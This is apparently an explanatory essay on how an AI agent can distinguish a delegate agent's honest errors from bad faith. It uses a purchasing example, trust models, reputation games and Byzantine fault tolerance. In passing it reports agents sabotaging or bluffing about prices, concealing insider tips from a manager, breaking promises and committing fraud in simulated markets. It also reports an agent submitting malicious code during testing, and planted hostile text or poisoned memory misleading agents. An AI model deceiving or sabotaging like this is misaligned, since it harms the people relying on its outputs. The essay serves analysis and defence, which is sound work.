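# How AI agents should tell incompetence from bad faith in other agents

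## What counts as error and what counts as bad faith in an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps, using tools or exchanging messages with other systems. Agents have begun to hand parts of their work to other agents, often ones built by a different company on a different model. Two technical standards, the Model Context Protocol and the Agent2Agent protocol, let an agent publish a list of its skills so that other agents can use them. The calling agent sees the list and the answers, but *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) points out that the agent cannot inspect the model or software behind them.

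An agent that has relied on another agent's wrong answer must decide how to treat the next one, based partly on why the first was wrong. An agent that lacks skill can still be useful on easier work, but one that set out to mislead may do the most damage on the tasks it is best at.

Suppose a small firm's purchasing agent has to buy 200 office chairs and asks a second agent, which collects prices, what two sellers charge. Seller A charges $120 a chair and Seller B charges $110. The second agent reports Seller A's price correctly but says Seller B charges $130. The purchasing agent orders from Seller A, and the firm pays $2,000 more than it had to. The purchasing agent sees nothing wrong at checkout, because Seller A charges the price it was told.

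The price-collecting agent is the *supplier*, the agent or tool whose output another agent relies on. The purchasing agent is the *receiving agent*. *Bad faith* means producing or shaping an output in order to mislead the receiving agent or damage its task, whether or not the supplier has conscious intentions. *Error* means a wrong output that neither the supplier nor anyone else produced or shaped with that aim.

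### Eight routes to the same wrong price

| Cause | How it produces $130 | Verdict on the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance slip | The supplier's model favoured "110", but random sampling picked "130" | Error |
| Lack of ability | The supplier cannot reliably read Seller B's price tables | Error |
| Misread request | The supplier priced a chair with armrests | Error |
| Stale data | Seller B cut its price last week; the supplier's stored copy is older | Error |
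| Conflicting instructions | The company running the supplier told it to add an optional assembly fee to Seller B's price | Depends on the purpose of the instruction |
| Hostile text | Someone planted a false price on a page that the supplier reads | Honest; the bad faith lies upstream |
| Bluff about confidence | The supplier could not open Seller B's page, guessed, and presented the guess as a price it had looked up | Depends on what the show of confidence is for |
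| Sabotage | The supplier read $110 and wrote $130 to steer the order to Seller A | Bad faith |

Chance slips happen because of how language models write. At each step the model scores the possible next pieces of text, and a sampling rule picks one, which is not always the highest-scoring. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gave two models a factual record and a yes-or-no question about it, and measured which answer each model scored higher before sampling. The models sometimes gave the false answer even when they had scored the true one higher. Where the sampling rule allowed the false answer, about one response in five was false. The rule allowed it in 123 of 480 cases for one model and 31 of 480 for the other, so the frequency of such slips depends heavily on settings that a receiving agent cannot see.

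An agent's lack of ability can be hard to spot. Mittal uses the term "confident-wrong" for a fluent, well-formed, incorrect answer that carries no sign of doubt, and treats it as the characteristic failure of agents that delegate to one another. Misreading a situation can even look like bad faith. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that tried to switch a chat window from Mike Chen to Mark Johnson, missed that the switch had failed, and sent Mark's password to Mike. A colleague who saw only the message might well suspect a deliberate leak.

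An honest agent, such as the supplier, is a *relay* when it passes on false or hostile content from elsewhere. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) adds the case of a malicious intermediary that drops warnings or forwards messages selectively. This changes what agents further down the chain do, even though every participant looks sound.

Conflicting instructions come from another principal, a person or organisation whose instructions the agent follows. The assembly fee might reflect an honest view that buyers want to know the full cost, or it might be meant to make Seller B look expensive. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports a real parallel in advertising. Twelve language models favoured sponsored products in their recommendations, but adding thirty tokens to the user's request removed this bias in every model, except for harmful sponsored products. The models were evidently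 able to recommend neutrally.

In another *MIRAGE-Bench* case, an agent met a question outside its task and answered "1-2 weeks" with no basis for the figure. Two papers treat such bluffing in different but compatible ways. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, count it as deception when a model overstates its knowledge or confidence to gain an advantage. The grading rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) don't count confident wording alone as deception, nor miscalculations, misreadings or mixed-up labels. A confident tone can be a habit left over from training or an attempt to get the receiver to rely on the answer, and the wording would be the same in both cases.

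### Bad faith without reading minds

Calling the $130 sabotage seems to require a claim about what the supplier had in mind, and such claims are disputed. In July 2026 AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that an agent it was testing had submitted a malicious code change to a real open-source project. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the institute's researchers could not yet tell when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or to what extent it had believed the situation was fictional. The researchers had the full record of the run, while a purchasing agent has only one message to judge from.

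*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) warns against describing such behaviour in mental terms. It compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of unwanted goals, with 1970s attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers read grammar into signs they had unwittingly prompted. One study it criticises counted an unexpected chess move as a possible attempt to confuse the opposing program, without ruling out that the model had played badly. The paper also likens a model to an actor, whose convincing portrayal of a gangster reveals little about the actor's own wishes. This is a good argument against inferring a lasting character from behaviour in a staged scenario. It is weaker against the narrower claim that matters to a receiving agent, that a particular output served to mislead it.

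A definition of bad faith that required an explicit plan would also miss many cases. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) describes games in which agents made public promises and often broke them. A judge model scored 20,428 of the resulting lies for how much awareness of deceiving the agents' written reasoning showed, and for most models the majority scored low. These low scores do not prove innocence, because written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what produced an answer.

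Several researchers therefore define deception by what it does. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in an earlier survey also called *AI Deception*, define it as systematically causing false beliefs while pursuing something other than the truth. Chen and colleagues are more exact. On their account a signal deceives when three conditions hold:

- the receiver's action brings the sender an actual or potential gain;
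- the action is reasonable given what the receiver now believes;
- that belief departs from what the sender itself believes.

Suppose the supplier earns a commission on Seller A's sales. Then the supplier makes money from the order, ordering from Seller A makes sense if Seller B really costs $130, and the supplier's own record lists Seller B's price as $110. The last condition brings back belief, a mental term the definition was meant to avoid, although for software a stored record can often stand in for a belief.

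Chen and colleagues use three observable marks to distinguish deception from hallucination (invented content with no strategy behind it). A deceptive signal becomes more likely as the sender gains more from it, recurs in similar situations, and measurably changes what the receiver believes and does. One wrong price cannot show either of the first two marks, so on this account the purchasing agent cannot tell deception from hallucination based on a single quote, however suspicious it looks.

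### A working test

A simpler question captures most of the idea: would the output change if misleading the receiver no longer served the supplier's goal?

If the supplier in the stale-data case also earned a commission from Seller A, removing the commission would not change its report. Its stored copy would still show $130, so it would still report $130, and the verdict would be error. In the sabotage case, the supplier read $110 and altered it to earn the commission. Without the commission, it would have no reason to alter the price and would report $110. The supplier stood to gain in both cases, so a motive alone proves little.

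The test is a close relative of the formal definition of intention that Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose. An agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that some other action would also bring it about would make that other action just as good for the agent. In simplified notation, let π be the policy that the agent followed, π′ an alternative, Y the outcomes in question, and EU expected utility, the average amount of what it is after that the agent expects to get. The agent intended Y if, for some π′:

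EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y held as it would be under π)

The definition also requires that no smaller set of outcomes would do, which excludes side effects. In the sabotage case, π is reporting $130, π′ is reporting $110, and Y is the sale going to Seller A. The supplier normally loses its commission if it honestly reports $110. If the sale were certain to go to Seller A anyway, the supplier would lose nothing by being honest and the inequality would hold, so the supplier intended the sale. It also intended the false belief, because the definition covers the steps necessary for an intended result. It did not intend Seller B's lost revenue, which is a side effect.

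Outsiders rarely know an agent's utility, so Ward and colleagues also define intention by behaviour. An agent intended an outcome if it acts differently once that outcome is guaranteed. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, told a user with a suspected heart attack to call for help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin. By their definition, it had intended to get the user to medical care. But the method can mislead. In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Read literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. More probably, the extra sentence revealed what the text was, or led GPT-4 to put caution ahead of helpfulness.

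Shkolnikov ran something close to the working test. In a simulated trading firm, a manager asked two models, each playing a trader who had acted on an inside tip, whether they had received non-public information. The preference for concealment was stronger when the manager did not already know the answer, by 33 percentage points in one model and 13 in the other. Concealment depended on whether it could mislead anyone, as the test requires. But the differences were 59 and 25 points for positively worded questions and only 8 and 1 for negatively worded ones, so a receiving agent that tried this once, with one wording, could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

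### Whose motive is it?

The test can give the wrong answer when applied only to the supplier. Suppose the supplier's developer trained it to inflate Seller B's prices in every reply. The figure would stay at $130 even if the supplier had nothing to gain, so it would look like an error. Applying the test to the developer's goal gives the right answer. An operator, the company that runs the supplier and writes its instructions, can also have a motive of its own, as can an attacker who has no authority over the supplier but gets text into its input.

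An AI agent's instructions can strongly affect whether it commits fraud. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) describes simulated markets in which expert sellers know better than their customers what the customers need. The AI experts' fraud rate was close to 100% or close to zero depending on their objective, whereas the rate for human sellers fell in between. It was often close to 100% when the AI experts had a self-interested objective or no stated objective, so an operator can't ensure honesty by leaving the objective unstated. It is also easy to mistake an attacker's motives for the agent's own. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites a study in which false content planted in agents' shared memory looked like a fault in the model's own values.

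Engineers were classifying such causes long before language models. The standard scheme comes from a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. They call the cause of a problem a "fault" and reserve "error" for the faulty internal state it produces, a narrower use than the one here. They first divide human-made faults by objective into malicious faults, which someone introduces to cause harm, and nonmalicious ones. They then split the nonmalicious faults in two ways. By intent, a fault is either nondeliberate (a mistake the person was unaware of making) or deliberate (a bad decision, such as breaking a procedure without seeing the danger). By capability, it is either accidental or due to incompetence. They added incompetence because some very harmful mistakes come from people unfit for the job they took on, and calling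 those mistakes accidents obscures this.

The scheme attributes malice mainly to developers, users and intruders, which suits the question of whose motive is at work. It also handles the relay well. An outside attack usually needs a vulnerability, or existing weakness, to get in, so the planted price involves a malicious fault by the attacker and very possibly an innocent one in the supplier. The scheme has room, too, for conduct that is neither a slip nor an attempt to mislead. Anthropic, reviewing separate security incidents involving its Claude models, identified "recklessness", a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. A supplier that skips a slow-loading page and fills in last month's figure to meet a deadline behaves in much the same way. It could have found the right price and had no wish to deceive, but it did not do what the purchasing agent needed.

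### Credulity and false accusation

The purchasing agent can misjudge the supplier in two directions. One is credulity, which here means treating bad faith as error. If the $130 was sabotage and the purchasing agent blames a stale copy, the firm loses $2,000 on this order and similar sums on later ones, for as long as the commission lasts. Losses from misplaced trust can mount quickly. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) describes an experiment in which the same false message led simulated agents with a trusting setting to take about 900 futile actions per run, and agents with a distrusting setting to take none. The message was false by design, though, so distrust could only help.

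False accusation means treating an honest supplier as if it acted in bad faith. Suppose the purchasing agent cuts off a supplier whose stored copy was merely out of date, when refreshing the data would have fixed the problem. If the agent has no other source for Seller B's prices, it keeps buying from Seller A at $120, and the firm loses the same $2,000 on each order of 200 chairs as it did because of the wrong figure. If the supplier was only relaying a planted price, cutting it off also leaves that price on the page for the next agent to read.

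## How do trust models separate ability from willingness?

When the purchasing agent learns that Seller B's chairs cost $110 and not $130, it has reason to trust the supplier less. It could lower its estimate of the supplier's *competence*, meaning how likely the supplier is to succeed at a task it tries to do. Or it could lower its estimate of the supplier's *willingness*, meaning how likely the supplier is to try to do what the purchasing agent needs. Most computer models of trust don't separate the two. They score an agent's trustworthiness as a whole, as Deljoo, van Engers and colleagues observe in *The impact of competence and benevolence in a computational model of Trust*.

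*Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000) is an influential exception. It describes trust as a set of beliefs that one agent holds about another, always in relation to some goal.

### Trust as a set of beliefs

Castelfranchi and Falcone list seven beliefs, four of which bear directly on why a supplier might fail:

- competence: the supplier is able to produce the result;
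- disposition: the supplier will actually do what is needed;
- willingness: the supplier has decided to do it and intends to;
- persistence: the supplier will not change its mind or drop the task halfway.

For an agent with intentions of its own, disposition means willingness and persistence. The other three beliefs are that the purchasing agent needs the supplier or is better off using it, that the goal will be achieved, and that the supplier is confident in its own ability.

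The model also separates internal causes (the supplier's ability and disposition) from external ones (opportunities, obstacles and interference). The $130 figure has an internal cause if the supplier cannot read Seller B's price tables, which is a matter of ability, or if it altered the price to earn a commission, which is a matter of willingness. If someone planted a false price on a web page, the cause is external interference, although a more able supplier might have spotted it.

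To turn the beliefs into a degree of trust, Castelfranchi and Falcone multiply them:

degree of trust = C(opportunity) × C(ability) × C(will do)

C(will do) = C(intention) × C(persistence)

Here C is the credibility, between 0 and 1, that the purchasing agent gives to each belief. Because the terms multiply, one very low value makes the result low. So a supplier that could easily find the price but won't look for it is no more useful than one that looks but can't read it.

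A high degree of trust is not enough for a decision. The purchasing agent also needs a threshold of trust above which it will rely on the supplier, and Castelfranchi and Falcone add a separate limit on acceptable damage. The agent might refuse to give any supplier the firm's bank password, however small the chance of misuse, because the loss would be intolerable.

### Two suppliers with the same score

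Suppose the purchasing agent is considering two suppliers, one clumsy and one reluctant.

| Supplier | Opportunity | Ability | Willingness | Degree of trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.513 |
| Reluctant | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.513 |

If these values are probabilities, both suppliers deliver a correct price about half the time. But the clumsy supplier is unwilling on 5% of jobs and the reluctant one on 40%.

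The two suppliers need different remedies. Sending prices to the clumsy supplier in a format it reads well might raise its ability to 0.9, which would raise its degree of trust to 0.77. Better incentives would help little, since even perfect willingness would raise its degree of trust only to 0.54. For the reluctant supplier, perfect ability would raise the degree of trust only to 0.54, while paying it a flat fee instead of a commission would raise the figure to 0.77 if that raised its willingness to 0.9. A purchasing agent that had stored only the figure 0.513 would have no basis for choosing between a new data format and a new contract.

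A low value for willingness does not by itself indicate bad faith. The reluctant supplier's 0.6 could come from an intention of 0.6 and perfect persistence, or from perfect intention and a persistence of 0.6. In the second case, the supplier starts every search intending to finish it but gives up when a page loads slowly, so shorter jobs would help it more than a new contract would.

The formula has a more serious gap in cases of bad faith. It covers the chance that the supplier will do the job but not what happens if it doesn't. A supplier that returns nothing delays the firm, while one that returns a false price costs it $2,000. Greater ability always raises the degree of trust, even though it also helps a saboteur choose a false price that nobody will question. Castelfranchi and Falcone mention a sense of safety, or "unharmfulness", as part of what people mean by trust, and Deljoo and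 colleagues list harmfulness among the beliefs in the wider theory, but the 2000 formula has no term for it.

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a well-known paper in management research, divides willingness differently, into benevolence and integrity, which together with ability make up trustworthiness. Benevolence is the extent to which the other party wants to do the truster good, and integrity is its adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable. A supplier could have one without the other. A supplier that cared nothing for the firm but followed a strict rule against misreporting prices would report $110 even with a commission at stake. A benevolent but lax supplier might round prices or hide its own mistakes to spare the purchasing agent trouble. Removing the commission protects the firm from a supplier without integrity only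 until someone offers that supplier another reward.

### When the parts depend on each other

Castelfranchi and Falcone assume that the credibility values are independent of one another, but their own paper contains a reason to doubt this. An agent that trusts a supplier's abilities, they write, also trusts it to create opportunities and to deal with outside problems. A high value for ability should therefore raise the value for opportunity.

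How much this matters depends on the two values. The clumsy supplier has an ability of 0.6 and a willingness of 0.95, so it must be both able and willing on 55% to 60% of jobs, however the two are related, and the product of 57% is close enough. If both values are 0.6, the product is 36%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. It would be 60% if the supplier skipped exactly those pages it could not read. It would be 20% if the supplier was honest mainly about small sellers whose pages it read badly, and shaded the prices of large sellers, whose pages it read well, because they paid the commissions. A supplier in bad faith has a strong incentive to behave in the second way.

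Estimates of ability and willingness can also depend on each other even when the traits themselves are independent. *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) reports that human participants' ratings of competence, benevolence and integrity were highly correlated. This suggests a halo effect, in which people judged someone who seemed competent to be kinder and more honest too. Multiplying such ratings counts one impression twice. If the purchasing agent responds to a wrong price by lowering its estimates of both ability and willingness from 0.9 to 0.7, their product falls from 0.81 to 0.49. If it lowered only one estimate, the product would fall to 0.63.

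Deljoo and colleagues built a model that scores competence and benevolence separately, but it shows how easily the distinction can be lost in practice. The benevolence score averages the outcomes of the truster's own dealings with an agent, and the competence score averages the outcomes that other agents report. Both scores are based on whether a duty was fulfilled, fulfilled late or not fulfilled, so a supplier that broke a promise through lack of skill would lose marks for benevolence. The model then averages the two scores, which is riskier than multiplying them. An agent with a competence of 0.95 and a benevolence of 0.05 gets an average of 0.5 but a product of less than 0.05.

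Deljoo and colleagues note that existing versions of Castelfranchi and Falcone's model need experts to configure them by hand for each agent and task, and need explicit information about competence and disposition that may be hard to get. One alternative is to infer these hidden qualities from visible signs. Falcone, Piunti and colleagues tried this with simulated medical staff in *From Manifesta to Krypta*. Their agents placed a stranger in a professional category, such as surgeon or dentist, and in a category of disposition, such as cautious or distracted, then predicted how well the stranger would do a given job. But the simulation left out deceptive signs. AI suppliers publish their own lists of skills, so a purchasing agent that reasoned this way would be easy to fool.

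### Is trust only a probability?

Many social scientists would see no need to separate ability from willingness. In 1988 the sociologist Diego Gambetta defined trust as the truster's subjective probability that another party will perform a particular action. On this view the purchasing agent needs only the 0.513.

The economist Oliver Williamson argued in *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization* (1993) that if trust is a calculated risk, calling it trust adds nothing and may mislead. One of his examples was a London merchant bank that lent a Norwegian shipowner £200,000 after a telephone call, with no contract. The sociologist James Coleman had described this as a clear case of trust. Williamson replied that the bank knew the shipowner better than its rivals did and had the best prospect of future business with him, which explains the loan without reference to trust.

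Cohen (2014) defends this argument in *Genuine, non-calculative trust with calculative antecedents* and extends it to Mayer and colleagues, who define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects the other party to act as needed. Cohen argues that this expectation is still a calculation. He would reserve the word "trust" for relying on another party's commitment without contracts, sanctions or monitoring. On this view, a purchasing agent that checked every price might be acting sensibly, but it would not be trusting its supplier.

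Castelfranchi and Falcone concede that Williamson would be right if trust were simply subjective probability, but they reject that premise for two main reasons. First, a probability has to be based on something, and only a theory of the other party can explain which facts should change it. They imagine an anxious father who wants to know whether a young man is safe company for his daughter. He asks his son about the young man's character and upbringing rather than for a probability, and he ignores the colour of the young man's car. Second, someone who knows only that the probability is low can do little but hope, whereas someone who knows why it is low can offer training, a contract or closer supervision.

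This is a strong argument against reducing trust to one number, but a weaker one against using probability at all, because each part of trust can have its own probability. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) criticizes Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory for lacking rigorous definitions, and presents a formal logic in which trust in competence and trust in disposition are separate beliefs, each with a probability.

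In a game that illustrates one trust model, Alice has $10 and Bob has $5. If Alice invests her money with Bob, he turns their combined $15 into $40, then either splits it equally or keeps it all. Alice is certain of Bob's ability, so she is unsure only about his willingness to share. If she cares only about her own money, she should invest when the chance that he will share is above one half. If Bob were certain to share but might lose the whole investment, her uncertainty would be about his ability, and the same threshold would apply to his chance of success.

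Castelfranchi and Falcone also claim that an agent might reasonably rely on one supplier and not another when both carry the same overall risk. They explain this partly by differences in people's personalities and rules of thumb, which describes such choices without justifying them. If both suppliers fail equally often and each failure does the same damage, the purchasing agent has no reason to prefer either for a single order. Whether a supplier fails from inability or unwillingness matters when one kind of failure does more damage, or when the agent will order again and there is a chance to fix something first.

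### What should a failure change?

Falcone and Castelfranchi (2004), in *Trust Dynamics*, reject what they call the trivial idea that success always increases trust and failure always decreases it. In their view, the truster must work out what caused a result before revising its beliefs.

In the chair example, if Seller B's website had been showing every visitor the wrong price, the purchasing agent would lower its estimate of opportunity but keep its estimates of the supplier's ability and willingness. It would also expect other suppliers to make the same mistake. If the supplier had misread a table, the agent should lower only its estimate of the supplier's ability, and perhaps only for tables of that kind.

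The same caution applies to success. A correct price on an order of two chairs is decent evidence of ability but poor evidence of willingness, because a supplier planning to cheat on a large order would also have reported it correctly.

Interpretation takes resources, though, and may never reveal the cause. A purchasing agent that refused to revise its trust until it was sure could keep buying from a saboteur indefinitely. A more workable reading of the 2004 claim is that the agent should divide blame among the possible causes according to how probable each is.

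Falcone and Castelfranchi add that trust can change how trustworthy the other party is, making the original prediction come true or fail. For example, a supplier that learns the purchasing agent no longer checks its prices has a new opportunity to cheat, and a supplier that keeps losing business over honest mistakes has less to gain from staying honest.

### Competence and integrity in a repeated game

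*A Framework for Decomposing Reputation in MAS into Competence and Integrity* (Smith and desJardins, 2005) tested whether it helps to model competence and integrity separately in multi-agent systems (MAS). It used the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect (cheat). If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Smith and desJardins multiplied the payoffs in each round by a random number that averaged 1 but was occasionally much larger. A player could therefore cooperate when the stakes were low and defect when they were high, as confidence tricksters do.

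They modelled competence as the probability that a player carries out the move it has chosen. They modelled integrity as a commitment to keeping a good reputation, represented by a discount factor, γ, which is how likely the player thinks another round is. This is much narrower than integrity in Mayer and colleagues' sense, since a player with a high γ is honest only because honesty benefits it.

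A rough calculation from the payoffs shows how γ governs cheating. Assume that cheating once ends cooperation for good. When the multiplier is M, cheating a cooperative partner gains 2M points now and loses an average of 2 points in each later round. The expected number of later rounds is γ/(1 − γ), so cheating pays when

M > γ/(1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9, the stakes must be more than nine times the average, which happens in about one round in 8,000. With γ at 0.8, they must be more than four times the average, which happens in about one round in 55.

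Smith and desJardins started with 50 players for each of six strategies and ran the contest for 1,000 generations, with better scorers more likely to reproduce. Three strategies were classics: always cooperate, always defect, and tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies its opponent's last move. The three new strategies all used estimates of both players' competence. One also used both players' γ, another used only its own γ, and the third used only its partner's. They gave the players correct estimates throughout, so the players did not have to learn anything.

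| True γ | Competence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 | Always-defect died out; no other strategy had an advantage |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | The strategies that used both γs or only their own eliminated all the others |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | Tit-for-tat won; those same two strategies survived in low numbers |

In the second result, the winners' advantage seems to have come from knowing when to cheat rather than from modelling other agents' integrity. The strategy that considered only its partner's γ died out, while the one that considered only its own γ did well. Smith and desJardins represented tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperators by a γ of 1, so a strategy that looked only at the partner's γ would never have cheated them, however high the stakes. This probably explains why it lost.

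The third result is more useful for an agent that deals with fallible suppliers. At a competence of 0.8, a player that means to cooperate defects by accident in one move out of five. Even if both players always mean to cooperate, at least one of them defects by accident in 36% of rounds, and about three quarters of games contain an accidental defection.

The new strategies had enough information to expect this. But Smith and desJardins designed them to assume that any player who suffers a defection becomes "grim" and defects for the rest of the game. On that assumption, one slip ends cooperation. When slips are so common, there is little future cooperation to protect, so immediate cheating looks more attractive. Tit-for-tat won without estimating anybody's competence, because it retaliates but resumes cooperating as soon as its opponent does. Separate estimates of competence and integrity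 are of little use to an agent that responds the same way to intended and unintended defections.

The thesis proposal *A Model For Trust And Reputation*, from the same research group, added forgiveness and forgetfulness to the things to model. The journal paper that followed, *Learning to trust in the competence and commitment of agents* (Smith and desJardins, 2009), dealt with the other obvious limitation by having agents learn about their partners during play instead of receiving ready-made estimates. It used the Harsanyi transformation, a game theory method that treats ignorance about an opponent as uncertainty about which of several possible types the opponent is. The agent considered competing hypotheses about its partner as the game went on, and performed well against fixed, classic and learning strategies. The abstract describes γ more accurately, as a belief in future interactions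 rather than as integrity.

When a supplier is an AI agent, its operator is often the one who stands to lose future business. A company that wants repeat business has a reason to keep its agent honest, but that reason is much weaker if the company can quickly reopen under a new name.

### Do language models represent the parts of trust?

A receiving agent built on a language model is not programmed with Castelfranchi and Falcone's formula, but it may have learned the distinction between ability and willingness from human writing. Recent studies have looked for this distinction in different places.

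In *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models*, Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-J-6B, a small open model, represents trust and a range of other concepts internally. For each concept, they had GPT-4o write 100 one-line stories in which a software engineer showed the quality towards a colleague and 100 in which she showed the opposite. They ran the stories through GPT-J-6B, averaged its internal activity for each set, and took the difference between the averages as the model's vector for that concept. They then measured how closely each vector's direction matched that of the trust vector, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

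Willingness scored 0.886 and competence 0.850, both well above the 0.6 the researchers treated as significant. Integrity scored 0.558 and benevolence −0.143. The concepts in Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory had the highest average, 0.730, while those in Mayer and colleagues' theory averaged 0.453. That gap depends heavily on which words the researchers assigned to each theory. The list for Mayer and colleagues included risk, which scored −0.846. Without risk, the list's average would be about 0.62.

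The study shows that willingness and competence both lie close to trust in this model, but not that the model separates them. Because both vectors point so nearly in the direction of trust, their similarity to each other must be at least 0.51. Some of this similarity may reflect a general impression of a good colleague, like the human halo effect, although the negative score for benevolence does not fit that explanation well.

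*A closer look at how large language models trust humans* examined behaviour instead. Across five scenarios, including lending money and hiring a babysitter, models and human participants read descriptions of people with high or low competence, benevolence and integrity. Both groups reliably told the high levels from the low ones, and in most scenarios competence and integrity led to more favourable decisions, such as larger loans. The models differed most from people on benevolence. Most models counted it in a person's favour in most scenarios, while people relied much more on competence and integrity. In the loan and donation tasks, some models treated benevolence as a drawback once they had taken the other two qualities into account. Models can evidently use the distinction when they are given a description of these qualities, but a purchasing agent that sees a wrong price has no such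 description.

*Can LLMs Reason About Trust?*, a pilot study by Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2025), comes closer to that situation. The researchers gave four models conversations between a professor and a prospective PhD student named Alex. They asked the models to assess each person's willingness, competence and safety, and defined all three terms in the instructions. One researcher wrote reference answers, and the team scored each model from 0 to 3 for agreement with them. On the first conversation, all four models scored 3 for identifying the two people's goals, but none scored above 2 for willingness.

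In the fourth conversation, Alex has missed a second deadline without asking for help. GPT-4o's answer was that both sides were still willing and that the main doubt was about Alex's competence. In the reference answer, the missed deadlines had led the professor to doubt both Alex's willingness and his competence. Alex said he had spent too long trying to fix an unstable model, which suggests a problem with competence rather than willingness, but only if the professor believes him.

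## When can an agent ignore the motive and guard only against wrong output?

The firm that overpaid for its chairs lost $2,000, and would have lost the same amount whether the supplier had misread a table, kept an old copy of the page or altered the price to earn a commission. The purchasing agent might therefore do better to stop asking why prices are wrong and focus on keeping wrong prices out of its orders.

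Motives are hard to establish, even for researchers with the full record of a run, but a price is often easy to check. For example, the purchasing agent could put 200 of Seller B's chairs in a basket and read the total at checkout before choosing a seller. The total shows what Seller B will actually charge, so it exposes the false $130 whichever of the eight causes listed earlier produced it, even if someone planted the price on another page. The check also protects the agent against causes nobody has thought of, and it doesn't require the agent to accuse anyone.

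This argument assumes that the check works equally well against every cause of wrong output, and many checks don't. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can verify, which is about as strict as checking gets. Yet the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes and bugs, from malicious ones, which may exploit bugs in the system to mislead the user. Extra steps may be necessary to rule out malicious attempts.

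### Planning for any fault at all

Computer scientists have worked out in detail what a system needs in order to ignore motive. A *Byzantine fault* is a failure in which a component may behave in any way, including sending false or inconsistent messages. The definition covers both a damaged chip and a saboteur, so a system that tolerates Byzantine faults does not need to tell them apart.

The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). A commanding general sends his lieutenants an order to attack or retreat, and the lieutenants compare what they heard. Any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. The messages are unsigned, so a traitor can claim to have received any order.

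With three generals, one traitor can defeat any method. Suppose Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, while Lieutenant 2 reports hearing "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages in both cases. He must attack, in case the commander is loyal. But if the commander really did tell Lieutenant 2 to retreat, Lieutenant 2 must retreat for the same reason, so the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

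A fourth general solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the other two what he heard, then follows the majority of the three reports. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true reports and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they have the same three reports and reach the same decision. In general, surviving f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals. If 3f were enough, three generals could each play the parts of f generals and survive one traitor, which is impossible.

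Signatures make the task easier when messages arrive on time. A lieutenant cannot misreport an order that carries the commander's signature, and lieutenants who compare their orders can catch a commander who signed two different ones.

The comparison with crash faults, in which a component works correctly until it stops, depends on timing. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, set out how many participants a group needs in order to agree despite f faults:

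| Timing | Crash faults | Byzantine faults, signed messages | Byzantine faults, unsigned messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous: messages arrive within a known time | Any number of faults is tolerable | Any number of faults is tolerable | 3f + 1 |
| Partially synchronous: a time limit exists but is unknown, or holds only from some unknown moment | 2f + 1 | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 |
| Asynchronous: no time limit | No guarantee with even one fault | No guarantee with even one fault | No guarantee with even one fault |

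Decentralized Thoughts (2021), a blog on distributed computing, adds two qualifications. Even with signatures and reliable timing, participants need an honest majority if they must be able to prove their agreement. In the asynchronous case, randomized methods can tolerate crashes in fewer than half of the participants, or Byzantine faults in fewer than a third. These methods usually finish quickly but might never finish.

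Agents that talk over the internet are closest to the partially synchronous case, where tolerating one fault takes three participants for crashes and four for Byzantine faults. In a group of n participants, up to f may never answer, so each participant has to act on n − f replies. If the only faults are crashes, every reply is honest, and any two sets of n − f participants only need to have a member in common, which requires n > 2f. If faults are Byzantine, f of the replies may be false while the f missing participants are honest but slow. That leaves n − 2f honest replies, which outnumber the false ones only if n > 3f.

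Ignoring motive may take only one extra participant, but it also takes many messages, and the number grows quickly with the number of traitors. In the unsigned method, four generals exchange 9 messages to reach agreement despite one traitor, and seven generals exchange 156 to do so despite two. Lamport and colleagues see no way to reduce this number except by ruling out some kinds of failure in advance, for instance by assuming that a broken computer may stop responding but will never give a wrong answer.

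Agreement also doesn't make an answer true. If the input is faulty, the method guarantees only that everyone uses the same faulty value. Four price agents that read the same outdated copy of Seller B's page would agree on $130.

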